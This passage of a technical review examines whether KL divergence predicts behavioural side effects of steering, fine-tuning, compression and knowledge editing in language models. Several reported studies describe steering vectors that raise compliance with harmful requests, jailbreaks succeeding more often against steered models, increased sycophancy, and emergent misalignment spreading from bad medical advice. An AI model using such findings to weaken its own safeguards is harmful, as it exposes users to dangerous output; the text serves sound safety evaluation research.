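Raising the probability of a harmful response from 1% to 50% on some prompt requires a KL divergence of at least 0.64 nats over the whole response, as calculated earlier. All of that divergence can fall on the first token. The divergence at every later token would then be zero, and so would the median over tokens.

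In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of this kind when steering models for harmless purposes. They made two sorts of vector for three chat models. They derived one from 100 ordinary instructions paired with refusals and with compliant replies, to stop the models from refusing harmless requests. They designed the other to make the models answer in JSON, a format for structured data. Both had the intended effect. In Gemma-7B-it, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of outputs in valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%.

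Both vectors also made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. The researchers gave each model 400 plainly worded harmful requests. The compliance vector raised the share that Llama-3-8B-Instruct fulfilled from 2% to 38.5%, with little benefit in return, since the model already refused only 2% of harmless requests. The JSON vector, which had no connection with safety, raised the share that Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled from 0% to 11.5%.

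Xiong and colleagues computed KL at each token to see where the predictions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it changed. They used 125 harmful responses written by another model, and ordinary Alpaca responses. With either vector, KL was highest in the first few tokens of the response, especially after harmful requests, and then quickly levelled off at a lower value.

Teacher forcing gave both the original and steered models the compliant opening, and their predictions after it were much more alike. This suggests that the models differed mainly in how likely they were to begin such a response, but it does not prove that the early tokens caused the extra compliance. A direct test would change a few tokens and have the same model write the rest.

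### Swapping a few tokens

*Sparse but Critical* reports such a test for reinforcement learning. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained to solve mathematical problems, SimpleRL and DAPO, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence averages the KL from each model's distribution to the midpoint between the two. It never exceeds 0.69 nats, so extreme positions cannot dominate an average as they can with KL. By this measure, the predictions hardly changed at most positions.

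The researchers had one model write solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 32 attempts at each. Where the divergence exceeded a threshold, they drew the next token from the other model. The table counts only swaps that changed the token.

| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
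|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens with SimpleRL's was enough to match SimpleRL's accuracy, and replacing 5% of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's was enough to remove SimpleRL's advantage. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so the gains did not depend on one decisive token, though the first few swaps had a measurable effect. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable in context, and some would have seemed interchangeable to a human reader.

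On average, divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end, but in individual responses high values were scattered throughout. Supervised fine-tuning, a different kind of training in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed far more positions in the same base model.

The experiment measured an intended change on the kind of problem the training targeted. It shows that a small share of tokens can account for a large change in behaviour, but it does not show how often an edit has such effects on unrelated text.

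### High-KL tokens that hardly matter

In real models, too, a high KL can come from a trivial change. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used KL to look for differences between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The procedure was as follows:

1. One version answered everyday prompts from real users.
2. At each token, the researchers estimated the KL between the two versions from their 20 most probable tokens, and divided it by the sum of the two distributions' entropies. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is.
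3. At the highest-scoring positions, each version wrote 20 short continuations.
4. Another language model described how the two sets of continuations differed.

The differences were mostly in formatting or minor wording. In one place, one version always began a formula with two dollar signs and the other used a single dollar sign. In another, one version used Markdown headings and the other used bold text.

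Part of the explanation may be that these versions differed mainly in format. Tables appeared in 0.7% of one version's responses and 13.9% of the other's. But a separate method that compared whole responses also found that the older version had a more conversational, narrative style, while the search by KL found no difference that general.

The scoring formula also favours changes in formatting. Suppose the original and edited models each give 99% probability to a different symbol. The KL is 4.5 nats, the entropies add up to 0.11, and the score is about 40. If an edit raises the probability of a compliant opening from 1% to 50%, the KL is 0.64 nats, the entropies add up to 0.75, and the score is only 0.85. A researcher working down from the highest scores would see the change in symbols long before the change in refusals. Ranking by KL alone would narrow the gap but keep the same order.

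A short continuation may also end before the effects of a small difference in wording appear. In the token-swapping experiment, substitute tokens that looked harmless lowered the accuracy of the final answers. To find out whether a high-KL token matters, researchers should therefore let both models finish the response and compare the results.

### Medians, upper quantiles and maxima

Reporting the median alongside the mean shows whether an edit has changed the model's predictions at a typical position. In the worked case, the median distinguishes the two edits. But it would still be 0.001 if the KL at the 10 high positions rose from 2 nats to 20, so it can't replace the mean.

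Upper quantiles show how much the most affected positions changed, as long as there are enough of those positions. For the concentrated edit, the 99.5th percentile is 2 nats but the 98th is 0.001, so a report that gave no percentile above the 98th would miss the large changes. The maximum always captures the largest change, but it depends on a single position and tends to increase with the size of the corpus, so maxima are comparable only between edits tested on the same text.

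Quantiles can also show whether a few cases are responsible for a difference between methods. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) proposes a way of changing facts in a model by fine-tuning one of its weight matrices. The method, also called KLOD, had a lower mean KL than the alternatives. Its KL was also lower from the median test case to the 99th percentile, so the lower mean was not the result of a few unusual cases.

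None of these summaries shows which token positions changed. Ten high KL values at the starts of responses give the same quantiles as the same ten values at the ends of paragraphs.

### KL by position

Plotting KL against token position, as Xiong and colleagues did, shows changes that cluster at the start of the response. It is less useful for changes whose position varies between responses, because averaging many responses at each position can hide them.

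Separating the prompt from the answer also helps. Jeong and colleagues changed 3,000 facts in Llama3-8B-Instruct and measured KL on prompts about other facts. The last column below shows how often the model's most probable answer token stayed the same.

| Method | KL in the prompt | KL in the answer | Answer tokens unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 2.48 | 10.14 | 1.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 3.54 | 4.81 | 15.8% |
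| KLOD | 0.14 | 1.13 | 44.8% |

LocFT-BF had a lower KL than AlphaEdit on prompt tokens but more than twice AlphaEdit's KL on answer tokens. If a typical test had 10 prompt tokens for every answer token, the mean KL over all tokens would be 3.2 nats for LocFT-BF and 3.7 for AlphaEdit. LocFT-BF would appear more specific, although it preserved far fewer answers. For KLOD, the mean over all tokens would be 0.23 nats, a fifth of its KL on answer tokens.

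For a chat model, the answer is usually what matters, since the user writes the prompt. KL on the prompt's tokens can still help detect general damage, and it requires no extra computation.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores only the prediction immediately after the prompt, to avoid a problem with teacher forcing, in which the model is given the correct earlier tokens of an answer when it predicts each later one. Once it has been given "Massachusetts", a model may predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Such tokens are easy to predict even for a model that has forgotten the fact, so including them can make an edit look more specific than it is.

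First-token KL works well if the first token settles the answer, as it often does when a chat model either refuses or complies. It misses differences that appear only later in the answer. If the original and edited models both begin "She works at the" and then name different employers, the first-token KL could still be zero.

Answers longer than one token are also common. Jeong and colleagues found that they made up 77% of the new answers in a sample of 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture longer-range dependencies or other valid continuations. Reporting results for the first token and the rest of the answer separately would cover both cases.

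### KL without the target tokens

Even at a single position, KL combines intended and unintended changes. If researchers can list the tokens an edit should affect, they can remove those tokens from both distributions, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and compute KL again. For one target token, the full divergence splits exactly:

KL = d(p, q) + (1 − p) × KL(non-target)

Here p and q are the target's probabilities before and after the edit, and d(p, q) is the two-outcome divergence defined earlier. Suppose the edit in the cat example was meant to promote "roof", whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.2. The term d(p, q) is 0.0367 nats and the non-target KL is 0.0021. Together they give the full divergence of 0.0386, about 95% of which was intended.

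Jeong and colleagues' results show why this is useful. On the prompts whose answers they edited, KLOD and another method, UltraEdit, had almost the same full KL in the answer, 4.94 and 4.96 nats, but their non-target KL values were 0.15 and 4.65. KLOD changed nearly all of the answers as intended, while UltraEdit succeeded on only 36% of answer tokens and greatly rearranged the probabilities of the other tokens.

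KLOD was trained to minimise non-target KL on these same prompts, so its low value there partly reflects the training objective. On rephrased prompts, which are a fairer test, its non-target KL was 0.58 nats, against 8.12 for LocFT-BF. Full KL, unlike non-target KL, penalises the intended change along with the side effects. In a version of KLOD without the penalty on prompt tokens, training with full KL instead of non-target KL reduced the share of unchanged answer tokens on unrelated prompts from 41% to 33%.

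Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to steering. Their edits change the form of a verb, for example from "run" to "runs", and their off-target KL leaves out the verb forms that define the change. They steered with FishBack and five existing methods until each gave the new forms the same share of probability, then compared the off-target KL. In GPT-2 Small, the median ratio of an existing method's KL to FishBack's ranged from 1.4 to 6.5. In the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, it ranged from 1.8 to 3.6.

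These medians also conceal some variation. In GPT-2 Small, FishBack had lower off-target KL than its closest competitor in only 69% of cases. Each value is for a single next token, so it does not show whether the edits affected later text.

Non-target KL has two drawbacks. First, if the edited model gives the target a probability of 0.99, the other tokens share the remaining 1%, and a large shift among them will rarely affect what the model writes. Second, the method needs a list of target tokens, which is easy to draw up for verb forms but not for truthfulness or politeness. In compliance steering, openings such as "Sure" are the target only when the request is harmless, so excluding them everywhere would hide the most important side effect, a change in how often they begin replies to dangerous requests.

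### Overlap between the most probable tokens

Liu and colleagues also propose measuring the share of the k most probable tokens that the two models have in common, which is easier to interpret than a divergence in nats. With k = 1, this is how often the models' top choices agree. If a program always picks the most probable token, the next token changes exactly when those choices differ.

They tested the measure on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 2,000 edits with the editing method MEMIT, varying how strongly MEMIT protected other knowledge. As the protection weakened, KL rose and overlap fell, both steadily. Overlap with k = 1 also ranked 10 editing methods more consistently across two datasets than KL did, with a rank correlation of 0.97 compared with 0.75.

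Similar KLs can go with very different rates of agreement on the top token. A KL of 0.43 nats went with 77% agreement on one dataset, while a KL of 0.45 nats went with only 56% on the other. One possible reason is that the top token changes easily when two tokens are almost equally likely. If their probabilities move from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the KL is just 0.0008 nats, but this counts as a complete disagreement. A much larger shift can count as no change. If the top token's probability falls from 99% to 51% and one other token gets the rest, the KL is 0.62 nats, but the top token is still the same.

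The two measures can disagree about which edit is more specific. On the first dataset, the most strongly protected MEMIT edit had a KL of 0.015 nats and 95.4% agreement. Another method, WISE, had six times the KL, 0.09 nats, but 97.7% agreement. This would make sense if WISE left most prompts almost unchanged and changed a few drastically, as the concentrated edit did in the worked case. Confirming this would require the values for individual prompts, but Liu and colleagues give only averages for these methods.

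Increasing k makes the measure less sensitive to near-ties for the top token, but it can then miss changes in which of the likely tokens ranks first. *Sparse but Critical* reports that at the positions where the trained model, SimpleRL, diverged most from its base model, the two still shared over 80% of their top k tokens on average for k of 2 or more. More than 90% of SimpleRL's top tokens at these positions were already among the base model's top three. Training had mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model, and swapping tokens at such positions was enough to triple the base model's accuracy.

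## Whether KL tracks behaviour in experiments

KL has predicted behaviour best where researchers measured both on similar text. Training a model to keep KL low on ordinary conversations preserved much of its helpfulness. Compressed models with a higher KL changed more of their answers. But two compressed models with the same KL differed by 38 percentage points in accuracy, and steering methods that included a KL check still had side effects.

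### Training for a low KL

A steering vector that makes a chat model more cautious can also make its ordinary answers worse. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, tried to prevent this by first training the model to be less sensitive to steering on harmless text. They call the method KL-then-steer, and applied it to Llama-2-chat-7B:

1. Build steering vectors that contrast unpleasant concepts, such as crime, with harmless ones, such as tennis.
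2. Add one of these vectors, at a random strength, while the model processes ordinary conversations from a dataset called UltraChat.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the KL divergence between the steered model and the original, unsteered one.
4. Apply no vector in one batch out of eight, so that the model also keeps its abilities when nobody is steering it.
5. After training, steer the model with a different vector, which makes it more cautious about harmful requests.

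The training objective is the average of KL(steered || original), the reverse of the usual order, over vectors and conversations.

The researchers measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10. They also measured how often jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, produced a harmful response.

| Steering strength | MT-Bench, original model | MT-Bench, after KL training | Successful jailbreaks, original model | Successful jailbreaks, after KL training |
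|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| −0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 | 19.3% | 17.7% |
| −0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 | 17.6% | 17.6% |

Steering at a strength of −0.5 lowered the original model's MT-Bench score by 0.48 points and the trained model's by 0.20. At −0.75 the scores fell by 1.86 and 1.46, so the training prevented a much smaller share of the loss.

The last row is the fairest comparison because steering had the same effect on the target in both models. Jailbreaks succeeded equally often against both, as did a second attack that begins the model's reply with a harmful answer (74%). The model trained for a low KL still scored half a point higher on MT-Bench.

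Small differences in these scores may be noise, since four versions of the training procedure produced unsteered models that scored between 6.44 and 6.63. The paper gives no KL values for the finished models, so it does not show how much helpfulness a given reduction in KL preserves.

The benefit extended to a vector unlike those used in training. This vector discouraged sycophancy, here meaning picking whichever answer the user suggests. At a strength of −1, the original model chose the user's suggestion 41% of the time and the KL-trained model 35%. The KL-trained model was also more accurate on questions without a suggestion (44% versus 37%) and scored higher on MT-Bench (6.61 versus 6.45).

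In theory, this training could have made steering useless by removing all of its effects. Stickland and colleagues explain that steering still worked on jailbreaks because those prompts are unlike the ordinary questions used in training. For the same reason, a low KL on ordinary prompts can miss changes that steering makes to a model's responses to unusual ones, and those changes could just as easily be harmful as helpful.

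### Changed answers in compressed models

Compressing a model is not meant to change its behaviour, so every change is a side effect. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) studied pruning, which removes weights, and quantisation, which stores numbers less precisely. On seven sets of questions, quantisation changed accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

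Accuracy hardly moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer. In Llama 2 70B, the probabilities of the two leading options on MMLU differed by 0.76 on average when the model was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. One form of 4-bit quantisation changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

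On MMLU, the rank correlation between KL and the share of answers that changed was 0.981. This is good evidence that KL detects changes that do not show up in accuracy, but the researchers computed KL on the answer options of the test questions, not on unrelated text. Some of the correlation may also arise because heavier compression increases both.

Compression also changed behaviour outside multiple-choice tests. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 on MT-Bench before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 afterwards, depending on the method. When asked to start every sentence with the letter A, one 4-bit version capitalised the second word of each sentence. Among the larger models, those with more changed answers generally had lower MT-Bench scores. Some compressed versions of the smaller models scored higher than the originals, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading.

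### Comparing KL across texts

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026), a larger study, shows when KL values can be compared. It covers 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. Under teacher forcing, Felicio measured KL(original || compressed) and how often the most probable next token changed.

For one model on one corpus, the share of changed tokens grew roughly with the square root of KL, as the square rule for weak edits suggests. When the shares for two edited copies differed by at least 10%, ranking them by KL gave the wrong order in only 0.2% of cases. This error rate rose to 8.1% when the two KL values came from different corpora, and to 10.8% when the models could differ too.

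The reason is the averaging discussed in the previous section. In solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a few tokens account for most of the divergence. In Wikipedia text the divergence is spread more evenly, so the same mean KL goes with more changed tokens. By Felicio's median conversion factors, a mean KL of 0.1 nats means that the top token changes at about 7% of positions on GSM8K and about 15% on Wikipedia text. Even by this simple measure of behaviour, a cut-off of 0.1 therefore allows different amounts of change on different texts.

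The mean total variation distance was much more consistent. The share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times this distance, and ranking by it was wrong in only 1.3% of comparisons across models and corpora. Felicio explains the ratio by showing that compression shifts the logits much as random noise would. The ratio may not hold for steering, because steering pushes the logits in a chosen direction. Felicio also warns against assuming that it holds for fine-tuning.

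A weaker result holds for any edit. If the top token changes at some position, the total variation distance there must be at least half the gap between the two highest original probabilities. This is because the fall in the old top token's probability plus the rise in the new one's must be at least that gap, and neither change can exceed the total variation distance.

Suppose the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens is below 0.2 at 5% of positions, and the mean distance between the two models' distributions is 0.01. At the remaining positions, the top token can change only if the distance is at least 0.1, and a mean of 0.01 allows that at no more than 10% of all positions. The top token can therefore change at no more than 15% of positions. In real compressed models, the share of positions where the top token changed was typically 16% of this kind of limit.

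### The same KL with different results

Even on a single corpus, two edits with the same KL can affect accuracy very differently. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that both produced a KL of 0.10 nats on GSM8K and changed the top token almost equally often. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy on the problems by 33.3 points. Wanda, which also takes into account the activations each weight acts on, raised accuracy by 4.8 points.

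*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) offers a simple way to describe such cases. Suppose the original and compressed models disagree on V of N questions, in the sense that exactly one of them is right, and the compressed model is the one that is right in a fraction f of these. The change in accuracy is then

V(2f − 1) / N.

If two models each disagree with the original on 100 of 1,000 questions, one with f = 0.6 gains 2 percentage points of accuracy and one with f = 0.2 loses 6. KL compares each model's predictions only with the original's, not with the correct answers. Felicio cites work by Nikolić and colleagues on quantised models, which found that KL tracks the number of disagreements but not whether they raise or lower accuracy.

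Steering experiments show a similar gap between KL and results. Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, modified the truthfulness method of Li and colleagues by replacing its linear probes with small neural networks and using activations from several tokens of each answer instead of only the last. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B chose the correct answer to TruthfulQA questions, and its KL on OpenWebText.

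| Edit | Correct answers (%) | KL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 0 |
| Original intervention | 36.4 | 0.40 |
| New intervention | 50.2 | 0.43 |
| New intervention without the improved probe | 43.0 | 0.25 |
| New intervention without the additional tokens | 40.8 | 1.40 |

The original and new interventions had nearly the same KL, but the new one improved the score by about 17 points and the original by only 3. Without the additional tokens, KL more than tripled and the improvement was less than half as large.

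When the researchers varied the strength of the new method and the number of attention heads it modified, the target score peaked at a KL of about 0.5, so the settings with the lowest KL were not the best for the target. This does not show that a KL of 0.5 is harmless to other abilities.

To check for harm, Hoscilowicz and colleagues used three other sets of multiple-choice questions. Scores rose from 41.2% to 44.3% on ARC (KL 0.40), from 38.5% to 40.3% on MMLU (KL 0.10) and from 27.3% to 33.9% on OpenBookQA (KL 0.32). KL on OpenWebText does not depend on the benchmark, so the researchers evidently used different settings for each one, and the results do not show that any single edit improved all three scores. All three benchmarks also test factual knowledge or reasoning, which a truthfulness edit might improve, as Li and colleagues found with MMLU.

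The researchers conclude that KL is only a "sanity check" and that abilities need testing on varied benchmarks. They write that a very high KL may indicate damage, but that it is hard to say at what KL the damage begins, and that a model with a somewhat higher KL may still perform better.

### Effects on 67 behaviours

Measuring many behaviours directly shows how common side effects are. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* covers 67 behaviours, from explaining code to recognising harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers kept only vectors that reliably changed their intended behaviour, which left about 50 per model. For each vector they proceeded as follows:

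1. Steer the model at five strengths on 96 prompts, which include ambiguous requests, coding problems and borderline harmful questions.
2. Generate four responses to each prompt at each strength.
3. Have another language model score every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. Fit a line to each behaviour's score as the strength changes, and average the slopes over the prompts.

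The slopes form a "cross-effect matrix", with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Building the matrix took about 128,000 responses per model.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, which is roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the vector's full range of strengths. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points in a small control experiment, so the effects do not come from disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction.

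About 64% of the variation in the matrix of effects lay along a single axis, from brief answers to elaborate ones, so an edit can have dozens of side effects that mostly amount to a change in style. Other effects were harder to anticipate. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

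The scores are uncertain. A second language model largely agreed with the first, but a human rater, one of the researchers, met the preset standard for agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours. The overall frequency of side effects is more reliable than any single entry in the matrix.

The study limited the vectors' strength by requiring that steered text raise the unedited model's perplexity by no more than 20% and not become too repetitive. It did not limit KL, which also depends on how uncertain the edited model's own predictions are. The results show that steering can have many side effects even when the text stays fluent, but they do not show that a KL test would have missed them.

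The researchers also tried to predict side effects without steering the model. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in their effects on each other's behaviour. Steering with a vector that had low similarity to the refusal direction could still affect refusals. A better method estimated how each vector would change the activations a few layers later, then applied probes for the 67 behaviours. For the largest predicted effects, it got the direction of change right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. KL gives only one value per edit, so it can't predict the direction of change for each behaviour.

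### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé call their three measures, described earlier, general specificity (for unrelated abilities), control specificity (for behaviours close to the target) and robustness specificity (for those behaviours under unusual or adversarial conditions). They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

Their main experiment steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first row gives percentages before steering, and the others give changes in percentage points. The last two columns show how often the model gave a safe response to a harmful request.

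| Method | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safe responses, plain requests | Safe responses, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 84 | 55 | 97 | 55 |
| Difference in means | +8 | −7 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear probe | +10 | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| Supervised steering vector | +4 | −8 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +3 | −3 | −23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +9 | −1 | −3 | −25 |

Jailbreaks greatly increased the damage to safety, even though the researchers had built or chosen the vectors so that the models would still refuse harmful requests. Under jailbreaks, the share of safe responses fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. The test used 25 jailbreak prompts, each attached to 100 harmful requests.

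In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful requests with a jailbreak attached produced activations close to those of harmless requests. This may explain the result, since a vector that makes the model answer requests that look harmless would also make it answer disguised harmful ones.

Tests of general abilities were still useful. The supervised steering vector lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 62% to 33% and made its text much less fluent. For most other combinations, the changes in general abilities were not statistically significant.

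Goyal and Daumé used perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K to test general specificity, and did not measure KL. They found that an edit can leave these measures almost unchanged while weakening resistance to jailbreaks. KL might also have been low on ordinary text, but measuring it on the jailbreak prompts might have revealed the problem.

A second experiment steered models to rely on information in the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models still answered accurately when the prompt gave no such information, but irrelevant or misleading information confused them more than before steering.

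### Side effects despite a KL check

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used KL in *STEERINGSAFETY*. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to increase compliance with harmful requests, reduce false statements or reduce bias, then looked for side effects across 17 datasets covering behaviours such as flattery, moral judgement and political views.

When choosing a steering direction, they computed the average KL on Alpaca instructions at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its reply. They used a cut-off of 0.1, following Arditi and colleagues. The paper describes removing settings with a KL below 0.1, but this is presumably a slip for "above 0.1", since the cut-off was meant to limit side effects.

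The researchers summarised side effects as the root mean square of the changes in score on datasets outside the target area, which they call entanglement. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, and moral and political judgements changed most. The highest entanglement for any area exceeded 10% in Llama and was about 5% in the other two models. The change in reasoning ability stayed below 2%, so testing only reasoning would have made the edits look specific.

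Individual changes were sometimes much larger, and some social behaviours worsened by up to 76%. Steering models to answer harmful requests also consistently made them more sycophantic. Bias and political views shifted erratically when the researchers tried to reduce false statements, especially in settings without the KL check.

This last result suggests that the check helped, but it doesn't show that KL identified the harmful edits. Removing the check allows stronger edits, which would likely have more side effects anyway. Separating the two explanations would require comparing edits that affect the target equally but have different KL values.

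The check also covered only the first token of replies to harmless instructions, while the side effects appeared in longer conversations, political questions and moral dilemmas. Siu and colleagues therefore provide evidence that passing this particular KL check does not rule out side effects. A check on text closer to those behaviours might have worked better.

### Preventing bad advice from spreading

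A KL penalty can be very effective when it covers the right kind of text. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) studies emergent misalignment, in which a chat model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one field can unexpectedly start giving harmful or malicious answers in many others.

The researchers first trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, then tried to confine the effect to medicine. They tried two approaches, mixing in good advice from other fields and adding a KL penalty. For the penalty, GPT-4o turned medical questions and their good and bad answers into parallel examples from other fields, such as finance. Training then minimised both the loss on bad medical advice and the KL divergence from the original chat model on the parallel examples.

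| Training | Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice from other fields | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a KL penalty on other fields | up to 65% | 0% |

Only training with the KL penalty produced a model that gave bad medical advice without the behaviour spreading to other topics. The choice of text for the penalty probably helped. Its examples had the same structure as the medical ones but covered different topics, and they included bad answers, where any spread of harmful advice would be most visible.

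A weaker penalty could give a misleading result. Some models trained with one gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but became misaligned when the researchers scaled up the parameter changes from fine-tuning. The tendency was present but too weak to show in the original answers. Scaling did not have this effect on models trained with a stronger penalty. Researchers could test other edits the same way, by measuring behaviour and KL at a higher strength than they intend to use.

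When the researchers removed the KL penalty and continued training the narrowly misaligned model on bad medical advice, it became generally misaligned again. The general solution fitted the training examples better with smaller parameter changes, and random disturbances affected it less than the narrow one. This suggests that a model with a low KL after training may not stay close to the original if training continues.

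The generally misaligned model's KL divergence from the original chat model was about twice that of the narrowly misaligned model, on both general and medical questions. KL therefore ranked the two models correctly, but a factor of two is small given that the generally misaligned model gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time and the narrow model never did.

### The missing experiment

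These studies leave open whether edits with the same KL have similar side effects. Strengthening an edit usually raises both its KL and its side effects, so the two will often be correlated even if KL cannot distinguish a harmful edit from a harmless one. Felicio's comparison at 0.10 nats avoids this problem, but it covers only two pruning methods and one outcome.

A fuller experiment would compare many edits at the same KL:

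1. Take one model and prepare many edits of different kinds, such as steering, fine-tuning and unlearning, with random directions as a control.
2. Adjust each edit to several fixed KL values, such as 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 nats, using the same texts, token positions and order of comparison.
3. Measure each edit's effect on its target, because two edits with the same KL may differ greatly in how well they work.
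4. Have the edited models write full responses, and score these on a wide range of behaviours, including refusals under jailbreaks.
5. Compare how much side effects vary among edits with the same KL and how much they vary between KL values.

If side effects varied nearly as much among edits with the same KL as they did overall, KL would predict them poorly. If side effects varied little among edits with the same KL, researchers could justify a KL cut-off for that model and those kinds of edit. Repeating the analysis with near and distant texts, and with total variation distance, would show which measurement best predicts behaviour.

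For steering, part of this work has already been done. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* provides behavioural scores for about 150 vectors across three models, each at several strengths. Computing KL for the same vectors would require running the models over a reference corpus, but not generating or grading new responses. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering the model to take more initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed nine. Comparing the two vectors at strengths that give the same KL would show whether that difference remains.
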